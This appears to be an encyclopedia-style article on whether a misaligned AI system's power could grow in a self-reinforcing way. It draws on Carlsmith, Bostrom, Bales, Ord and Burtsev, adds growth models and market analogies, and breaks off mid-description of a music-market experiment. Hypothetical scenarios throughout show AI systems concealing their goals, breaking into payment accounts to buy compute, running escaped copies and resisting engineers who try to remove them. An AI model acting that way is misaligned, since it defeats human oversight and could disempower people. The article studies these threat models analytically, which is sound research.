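# Self-reinforcing accumulation of power by misaligned AI systems

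## The claim that power gained by an AI system breeds more power

Several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe depend on the idea that an AI system working against its developers' intentions could accumulate power in a self-reinforcing way, with each gain making later gains larger. For example, the system might get access to something valuable, such as a company's payment accounts, and use the money to buy compute, the computing hardware and running time that AI systems need. It could then run more copies of itself, which could win more access and repeat the process on a larger scale. People who make these arguments fear that this feedback loop could continue until humans had lost control of their own future.

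The chain can also start without a break-in. In one scenario from *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of one roughly human-level system as workers. The system has concealed its real goals, which every copy shares. The copies earn money, do research and use computing resources more efficiently so that even more copies can run. Over time AI systems vastly outnumber human workers and control enormous resources.

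Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe related cycles in AI progress as a whole, in which AI systems help improve algorithms, chips and chip manufacturing capacity, and better AI attracts more investment. They suggest that the early stages are arguably already visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. But these cycles can enrich a whole industry, including its human owners, without giving any particular system more power. The claim about misaligned systems is narrower and more demanding, because the gains must end up under the control of the system itself or a group of such systems.

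### Power, misalignment and disempowerment

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, capabilities, influence or control of others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, similarly defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. This includes money, compute and influence over people who have them.

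A misaligned system pursues objectives that its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. A share-trading system that tries to make money, as its designers intended, but loses it by misjudging a price has failed without being misaligned. He compares the two kinds of failure to an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

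A misaligned AI system can do harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns because of a flaw in its objectives. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system has no more power than before. It would be power-seeking if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power, and misaligned power-seeking is doing so in ways that humans did not intend. A system that never seeks power can cause only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people try to stop it.

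Disempowerment is a lasting loss of nearly all humans' ability to shape what happens to them. Extinction would be one form of it, but humans could also survive, even comfortably, while no longer influencing the world's direction.

### Why most goals favour more power

The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power applies even if nobody designs them to. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that a chess robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and could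 spend money on chess books and tutors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, whatever else they care about, but nobody thinks they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a system could pursue money without anything resembling greed.

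Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment that shows a rudimentary version of this. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned anything for handling objects, but both learned to take control of them. Hiders barricaded their room with blocks, seekers used a ramp to get over the barricade, and hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The environment is simple, and it is unclear how much planning the agents did. How far the thesis extends to more capable systems is disputed, and Carlsmith treats it as an empirical hypothesis.

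### Useful power and self-reinforcing power

The hide-and-seek agents sought resources, but their gains did not compound. Locking one block did not make more blocks available, and a team that had locked every object had nothing left to take. A resource can be useful for a goal even if having some of it does not make it easier to get more.

Let P be the power a system holds, U(P) how well its goal is achieved with that much power, and g(P) the power it can gain over the next month if it tries. Instrumental convergence is the claim that U rises with P for most goals, while self-reinforcement is the claim that g rises with P. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because g can stay flat or fall while U rises.

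Whether power compounds has large practical consequences. Suppose that two systems each hold $1 million and that each would do better at its task with any additional dollar, so instrumental convergence applies equally to both. One earns the same $1 million every month, and the other doubles its holdings every month. The second passes $1 trillion after 20 months, while the first takes about 83,000 years.

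Bostrom acknowledged limits to resource accumulation in the paper that named the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find it isn't worth spending what they have to get more. The same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power, and a latecomer could find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. His case for unlimited accumulation concerns a superintelligence that faces no serious rival and can build self-replicating spacecraft. The resources needed to launch one successful probe would then be enough for the whole expansion, since the probes make their own successors. Such an agent would have reason to keep expanding even if each new increment of resources helped its goal only slightly. The expansion continues because acquiring resources takes progressively fewer resources, which follows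 from the assumptions about technology and rivals rather than from instrumental convergence.

How hard power is to gain also affects whether an agent tries to gain it at all. Carlsmith observes that most people do not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He uses this to defend instrumental convergence by explaining why ordinary people seem to seek so little power. It also means that modest behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of what the same system would do if power became easy to gain.

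### Where the claim enters the case for catastrophe

Carlsmith set out the argument for catastrophe as six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a rough, subjective probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. His argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over humans would achieve, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

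| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises (2021) |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
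| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but in a May 2022 note he raised this estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new figure, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about premise 5. He asked readers not to put much weight on any of the numbers, since low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

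The idea that power breeds power matters most in the step from premise 4 to premise 5. The first four probabilities multiply to about 13.5%, the implied chance that misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Including premise 5 gives a 5.4% chance that they also disempower humanity. So on the 2021 figures, power-seeking that has already caused more than $1 trillion of damage stops short of disempowering humanity in 60% of cases. The chance that any single incident leads to disempowerment can be no higher than 40%, since premise 5 counts all the misaligned systems together.

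He gives reasons on both sides. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thinks damage of that size is very different from the loss of human control over the world. A system that seeks power may also fail to get it, because it needs hardware that others also want, has to hide from people who are looking for it, and may face correction, his term for noticing unintended power-seeking and preventing it from succeeding. But if premises 1 to 4 have all come true, people have already failed to prevent enormous damage, and he thinks recovery is far from certain.

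Premise 5 does not require an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Carlsmith chose not to assume one, saying that feedback loops can peter out and that anyone who expects them to explode has to justify it. Premise 5 also does not strictly require any system's power to compound. If people had already put AI systems in charge of most of the economy, misaligned ones might only need to keep the power they had. Compounding is necessary when the systems start with little power, as a few escaped copies on rented hardware would. The less power they start with, the more the argument depends on the shape of g.

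### What an AI takeover would have to involve

Even large gains in power by AI systems do not necessarily mean losses for humans. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, examines what would have to be true for AI systems gaining power to disempower humans. He begins by distinguishing power over other people from power to do things. Illegitimate power over others necessarily comes at someone's expense, but power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power to do things, so an argument that moves directly from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose it" confuses the two.

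Bales distinguishes three ways humans could lose. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation deprives people of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity without influence over the course of civilisation, though people could still live comfortably, for instance if they kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy.

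The argument draws on ten claims to get from AI power to the radical forms of these outcomes. Four concern goals: some AI systems are goal-driven, some of their goals extend over long periods and large scales, humans lack the control needed to keep those goals compatible with human flourishing, and seeking power helps the systems achieve those goals. Three concern the systems' position: they are much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they outnumber humans, and humans voluntarily give them substantial power. The last three concern circumstances: AI systems pass through what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which they are strong enough to control humans but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance; force serves them better than trade; and they gain power in ways that reduce the power of others.

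Radical disempowerment could follow even if some of the ten claims are false, and all ten together would not guarantee it. Bales finds the existing arguments for them speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover, but considers the question unsettled. His list does not include the claim that power makes it easier to gain more power, because he assumes that AI systems will acquire power when they seek it. He mentions two feedback loops in AI progress, one through better research tools and the other through profits and investment, and notes that diminishing returns could undermine both.

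Humans could lose power to misaligned AI systems without any single system dominating the world. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little say over their own fate although no one person or institution rules the Earth. Competing systems of similar strength could all gain power and leave humans with little, even if none gained on its rivals. Many systems with modest goals could also together take resources that humans need. Competition can also work in humans' favour, and Bales raises the possibility that they might ally with some systems against others.

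Whether an AI system's access, money, compute and copies would keep growing at an accelerating rate depends on four things. The first is whether returns rise or fall, since doubling the number of copies could double the new access they win or add only a little. The second is how much is lost to running costs, failed attempts, and people who revoke access or shut copies down. The third is whether the system gains relative to companies, governments and other AI systems, which can use the same money and hardware to grow. The fourth is whether it would stop once it had enough for its goal.

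## When a feedback loop grows, stalls or reverses

Suppose that the growth of an AI system's power, P, depends only on how much it already has:

growth rate of P = k × Pʳ

The constant k sets the overall speed. The returns exponent, r, sets how much faster P grows when P is larger. If r is 0, the system gains the same amount every month however powerful it becomes. If r is 1, doubling P doubles the monthly gain, as with savings that earn compound interest at a fixed rate.

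### Three kinds of growth

If k = 1 and P starts at 1, P reaches 36 at time 10 with a returns exponent of 0.5, and about 22,000 with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 1.5, P grows without limit as time approaches 2 (a vertical asymptote), so it has no value at time 10.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
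| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | no value |

The difference comes from how the percentage growth rate changes as P grows. When r is 0.5, each doubling of P cuts that rate by 29%, so successive doublings take longer (about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.7 units of time). When r is 1, every doubling takes about 0.7 units. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes a total of 2 units.

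All three cases are self-reinforcing feedback loops, because in each one gains raise later gains. So evidence that an AI system can use power to get more power doesn't rule out growth that keeps slowing in percentage terms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that help build better AI systems, noting that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

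The exponent usually combines several opposing effects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives one for AI research from a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Let λ be the power to which the number of researchers is raised in the equation, and β how strongly the using up of ideas slows progress. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of compute do all the research, more efficient software means more researchers, and the exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. With the illustrative values λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress heads for a vertical asymptote. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

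Researchers often try to infer from history which case applies. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the conventional reasoning. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, returns to research are high enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding further improvements, and fully automated research would keep accelerating.

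This inference is unreliable when r is close to 1. With the same starting values as before, exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 bring P to about 14,000, 22,000 and 38,000 at time 10. These curves might be indistinguishable in noisy measurements, but only the one with an exponent of 1.01 has a vertical asymptote, at time 100.

### A forecast of infinite population

Ord treats an asymptote in a model as a date before which something the model omits must change the trend, though the model may fit well until then. The asymptote does not mean that anything real will become infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it would.

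Human population provides a test. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord cites, found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years, which corresponds to a returns exponent of about 2. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar model to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. In their model, the population became infinite in late 2026.

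The model's projections were relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993, according to a historian quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). World population has risen from about 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion, but many countries now worry about low birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

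In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and argues that he never believed its doomsday date, because he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. Growth was limited by a change in the population's own behaviour, and decades of good fit to the equation had given little sign of it.

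### Losses that create a threshold or a ceiling

The basic equation leaves out losses, such as running costs, failed attempts and revoked access. Their effect depends on how they change with size. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose a system with power P gains 0.5P a year and loses a fixed 10 a year. The loss might be the rent on a minimum amount of hardware, or the work of a security team that shuts down the same number of copies each year however many there are. Gains and losses balance at a critical size of 20. Power grows above that size and shrinks below it. A system that starts at 19 initially gains 9.5 a year and loses 10. Its gains fall as it shrinks, so the feedback loop speeds up its decline, and its power reaches zero in about 6 years. A system that starts at 21 doubles in about 6.2 years.

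Some animal populations have a similar threshold. African wild dogs hunt in packs, and small packs find and catch prey less efficiently, so a population that gets too small may die out where a larger one would grow.

If a system's yearly gains and losses are both proportional to its power, P, there is no threshold of power above which it starts to grow. A system that gains 0.5P and loses 0.3P grows by 20% a year whatever the value of P, and one that gains 0.5P but loses 0.6P always shrinks.

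If losses grow with the square of P, doubling P quadruples them. This would happen if each copy's chance of attracting attention rose in proportion to the total number of copies, or if copies increasingly competed for the same customers. With gains of 0.5P and losses of 0.005P² a year, a system that starts at 1 reaches 11 after five years, close to the 12 it would have reached without losses. After ten years it reaches 60 rather than 148, and it then levels off just below 100, the size at which losses would equal gains. The result is an S-curve whose early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth.

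If gains are a × Pʳ and losses are b × Pˢ, where P is size, the two balance when P equals (b/a) to the power 1/(r − s). When r is greater than s, gains rise faster with size than losses do, so this balance point is a threshold below which P shrinks and above which it grows. When s is greater than r, losses rise faster, and the balance point is a ceiling that P moves toward from either side.

Cities provide a published example. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt et al., 2007) gives an equation in which a city's resources rise with its population to some power, while upkeep rises in simple proportion. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) recounts that measures such as economic output, wages and patents scale with population to a power of about 1.2. Because this exponent is greater than 1, the equation gives a critical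 size above which a city grows towards a vertical asymptote. The critical size can be very sensitive to upkeep. At an exponent of 1.2, doubling the upkeep per person raises it 32-fold.

Bettencourt and colleagues suggested that cities avoid the asymptote through major innovations that change the terms of the equation and start a new growth curve. Each new curve has its own asymptote, and a larger city has less time to make the next innovation. At an exponent of 1.2, a city ten times larger has about 37% less time. Wong and Bartlett speculate that a globally connected civilisation would eventually fail to innovate in time and collapse. Their extension from cities to civilisations is conjecture, but under the equation rapid growth can end in a crash as well as a plateau.

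A system can have both a critical size, below which it shrinks, and a ceiling. If it gains 0.5P a year and loses 10 plus 0.005P², the critical size is about 28 and the ceiling about 72. A system at 72 would recover from a sudden loss of 40, which would leave it above the critical size, but after a loss of 50 it would shrink to nothing. If the fixed loss rose by 30%, from 10 to 13, losses would exceed gains at every size, and the system would shrink wherever it started.

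### Accelerating growth without an asymptote

In the basic equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a feature of the particular formula. He replaces k × Pʳ with a general function, so that a quantity A, which in his paper is AI capability, grows at the rate f(A). Climbing a small step from any level A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), because the faster A is growing, the sooner it finishes the step. Adding up these times over every level from the starting point A₀ to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

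t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total time A needs to rise through all levels is finite, A passes every finite level within that time. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. If the total is infinite, there is no asymptote. An asymptote also requires A to keep growing at every level, since it could otherwise get stuck. When f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total is 1, so the asymptote comes at time 1. When f(A) = A, the total is infinite and growth is exponential.

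The function f(A) = A × log(A), where log is the natural logarithm, lies between these cases. The percentage growth rate is then log(A), which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But the logarithm rises too slowly for A to become infinite in a finite time. Instead, A grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

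Ord gives a plausible way for this to happen. If there are A AI researchers, each might contribute slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log(A). Total progress would then be proportional to A × log(A). He concedes that this is a narrow possibility, because a little duplicated work or a small slowdown as ideas are used up would easily move growth into another category.

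The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't establish whether it holds. This weakens the conventional inference from historical growth rates. Ord thinks measured returns above 1 should count as only limited evidence for an explosion, because returns could fall later. Weak returns could also strengthen later. Rising percentage growth doesn't prove that a blow-up will happen either. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the curve would be faster than exponential but would have no vertical asymptote.

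### Generation time

Each cycle of a feedback loop takes time. For example, an AI system has to train its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

If the generation time is fixed, an asymptote is impossible. Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² in each trip round the loop. It goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With one trip per year, A is only 2 after the first year, whereas continuous growth at a rate of A² per year would have made it infinite by then. Each later value is also finite, and only a finite number of trips fit into any period. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

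An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Trips that take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into two years, but trips that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to a total that grows without limit. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the Zeno condition holds and A grows past every finite level.

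If generation times shrink too slowly, growth has no vertical asymptote, however large the gain per trip. For example, if the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows astronomically fast but is still finite at any given time. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, A goes to infinity in a finite time.

Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who considered in 1985 what would happen if AI systems did the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, AI researchers running on the faster machines would complete the next in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. But chip factories take time to build, and some steps in making chips cannot be shortened indefinitely.

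Ord expects every feedback loop in AI research to have a minimum generation time. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving how companies train models takes months. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software around its model, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

He sketches a plausible course for AI progress on this basis. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over the work, the time between generations shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally it levels off, perhaps because of limits in hardware, algorithms or training data, or flaws in the system that began the process. It could level off far below the highest possible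 intelligence.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a compatible result with a different model. He uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes further progress. The effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. The length of the cycle limits how fast they can compound. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress from an improvement can at most double every six months, however many people and computers work on the problem.

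The ratio can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder. In one of Burtsev's simulations, which uses illustrative values, the ratio rises slightly above 1 and drops again well before AI reaches a level he uses to represent human-like general ability. AI keeps its earlier gains and still reaches that level in about 13 years, compared with 24 without the loop.

Ord and Burtsev write about AI research, but their conclusions about delay also apply to power. A system that earns money to run more copies of itself has to wait for customers to pay and suppliers to provide machines, and it cannot push those delays towards zero on its own. An asymptote in power is therefore very unlikely.

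That is only limited reassurance. The imagined system whose $1 million doubled every month had a fixed generation time, and it still passed $1 trillion after 20 months. Ord adds that AI progress could be dangerous even if it only became ten times faster and its growth curve kept the same shape, because a decade of progress would then happen every year.

### Power is not one quantity

These equations all represent power as a single number, but money, compute, access to computer systems and influence over people are different kinds of power. An AI system may be unable to exchange one for another.

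The choice of measure can change the apparent shape of growth. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear on the usual rating scale and exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. He also imagines a system whose average time between mistakes rises to infinity only because it now gets every task of a certain kind right. Similarly, an AI system's wealth could grow rapidly while its influence over governments barely changed.

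*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two quantities that grow in the research loop. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Better efficiency is like having more researchers, while better capability is like those researchers being able to do new kinds of work.

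A feedback loop can run through several resources even if none of them directly produces more of itself. Suppose a system's compute earns money and its money buys compute, each in simple proportion, so that both grow exponentially. If suppliers then refuse to sell it more compute, breaking that one link makes its money grow only linearly, because a fixed stock of compute earns the same amount each year.

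Strong returns in one link can also compensate for weak returns in another. If money grows at a rate proportional to the square of compute, and compute at a rate proportional to money to the power 0.6, the product of the exponents is 1.2. Because this is above 1, both quantities become infinite in finite time in a continuous model, even though money buys compute with diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a more elaborate version in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns.

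When a system needs several resources together, the scarcest one limits its growth, whatever the returns on the others. Suppose an operation needs money and hardware in fixed proportions, and its money doubles every year while the hardware it can get grows by 25%. After five years it has 32 times as much money but only about 3 times as much hardware, so the operation is about 3 times as large. In AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies compute for experiments and data for training as inputs whose slower growth could hold back the feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds energy and human decisions.

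How much a shortage matters depends on how far other resources can replace the scarce one. Better software lets a system run more copies of itself on the same chips, for example, but it doesn't remove the need for chips. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough.

The amount of spare compute at the start also matters. In an illustration by Burtsev, the compute that AI systems need rises 100-fold between two levels of ability, while the available supply grows by a little over a quarter each year. The supply never limits progress if it starts at eight times what AI needs at the lower level, but if it starts at only twice that amount, the supply runs short before AI reaches the higher level.

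The scarcest resource can also change as a system grows. A few copies on rented machines might be short of money, while millions of copies might be short of chips or electricity. A returns exponent measured while money was the constraint would then be a poor basis for predicting growth after hardware became scarce.

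## Increasing returns and winner-take-all markets as economic precedents

Self-reinforcing gains are common in markets, where a product that gets ahead can become easier to sell. Economists call this increasing returns. They traditionally assumed diminishing returns, under which further gains get harder as a product spreads. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), W. Brian Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as its use grows because suitable dam sites become scarce, and so shares the electricity market with other sources. With increasing returns, one competitor can end up with nearly all the customers, which is called a winner-take-all market.

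Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market with increasing returns would go to whichever firm "first gets a good start", but he couldn't say which firm that would be. W. Brian Arthur argued in a 1989 *Economic Journal* paper that small chance events decide the winner. If power worked like these markets, a misaligned AI system might need only a small early advantage to become dominant.

### Where increasing returns come from

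*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, summarises the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified.

Set-up costs are one source of increasing returns. If a product costs $1 billion to develop and $10 per customer to supply, the average cost is $1,010 with a million customers and $20 with 100 million. Learning is another source, since makers and users get better with practice. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in the air. Coordination is a third, because some products, such as telephones, are worth more to each user when others use them. Economists call these benefits network effects. They can also come from supporting services, such as the repair shops and filling stations that make cars more useful. Finally, expectations can be self-fulfilling, because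 people who want to avoid being stuck with a failed product choose the one they expect others to choose.

An AI system seeking power could benefit from some sources of increasing returns. Once it had worked out how to run one kind of business or break into one kind of software, many copies of it could reuse the method at little extra cost. Network effects would help it less, unless it ran a service that people joined because others had.

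### Two competing technologies

In Arthur's model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time, and each must choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Nobody can wait, and each person takes whichever is worth more to them on arrival.

Suppose that each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. People follow their own preferences until one technology leads by more than 20 adopters. Until then, each choice moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. The lead eventually passes 20 in one direction, on average after 441 people have chosen. Everyone who arrives later picks the leader, including those who would otherwise have preferred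 its rival.

A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, and even complete knowledge of people's preferences doesn't help predict the winner. A small subsidy that makes B worth 0.5 more from the beginning raises its chance of winning to about 62%. The same subsidy has no effect if it starts 1,000 adopters after A has taken over. By then, B would need a subsidy of about 100 to attract even the people who naturally prefer it.

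The result also depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If earlier adopters could never add more than 1.5 to a technology's value, everyone would choose the technology they naturally prefer, and A and B would split the market. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive when the gains from learning run out. He also assumes that anyone may use either technology, so nobody owns the winner or profits from its success.

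### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how early luck can have lasting effects. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first draw is equally likely to be either colour. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After two draws the urn holds four balls, and it is equally likely to contain one, two or three red ones. This pattern continues, so when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

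In any one run the share of red balls settles, because each new ball changes it less than the one before. With 100 balls, an extra red one raises the red share from 50% to about 50.5%, and with 10,000 it raises it to 50.005%. A colour with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of getting the next one, so on average its share stays the same. In about one run in five, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls, but neither takes over completely.

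The outcome changes if the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square, or the square root, of its number of balls.

| A colour's chance is proportional to | Chance that the next ball is red if 60% are red | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its number | 55% | Both shares approach 50% |
| Its number (the Pólya urn) | 60% | Shares settle at an unpredictable level |
| The square of its number | 69% | One colour's share approaches 100% |

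Under the square rule, there is a 54% chance that every later draw will match the first. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues about urns of this general kind. The theorem states that if the advantage of being ahead grows without bound, one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, though nobody can say in advance which colour it will be.

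The three rules correspond to returns exponents below, equal to and above 1. Evidence that success breeds success is therefore not enough to predict a monopoly, because the leader's advantage must also be more than proportional to its size. Even then, the urn gains only one ball per draw, so the winning colour eventually grows at a constant rate. The model describes who gets the gains and doesn't imply that total gains will accelerate.

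### Path dependence and the keyboard dispute

In its broad sense, path dependence means that earlier events affect which outcomes are possible later. Pierson prefers a narrower definition, in which each step along a path makes further steps in the same direction more likely because switching costs rise. Lock-in is the state in which ordinary incentives, such as a modest subsidy or a slightly better alternative, no longer cause a switch.

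The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes and his partners rearranged an alphabetical keyboard in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop their typewriter from jamming. David estimates that Americans had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, when rival designs were multiplying. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a single row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

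David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which typists developed in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY machines. Businesses then had reason to buy the keyboard that typists knew, and typists had reason to learn the keyboard that businesses owned. Retraining people was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David dates lock-in to the mid-1890s and calls QWERTY "the wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

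In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the claim that QWERTY is inferior, concluding that it is about as good as any alternative. Their article *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) gives the details. In the Navy report, 14 typists' speed rose by 75% after retraining on Dvorak keyboards, compared with 28% for 18 typists who had extra training on QWERTY. But the experimenters measured the two groups' progress differently, which reduced the gains recorded for the QWERTY group. Earle Strong, a later researcher, reported that Dvorak ran the experiment himself and held the patent on his keyboard.

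Strong carried out a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. After that, they improved more slowly than equally skilled typists practising on QWERTY. Other studies have found differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts.

The evidence that QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak is therefore weak, but this doesn't settle whether lock-in happens. A standard can last over a century because switching is expensive, even if it isn't a bad one. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested more directly whether markets get stuck with inferior products, and found no examples in their laboratory markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

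Who benefits from lock-in matters more for the accumulation of power than whether the best technology wins. Remington did not gain control of the typewriter industry when its QWERTY layout became the standard. Rival manufacturers adopted the layout, and several did well. An AI system could similarly introduce a method that becomes standard but gain no lasting advantage from it, because its competitors would use it too.

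### Experiments with random early success

History happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a market leader succeeded through luck or quality. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people took part across two successive experiments.

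In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random into eight groups, or "worlds", of about 700 people each. These participants could also see how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads, which made their popularity more noticeable.

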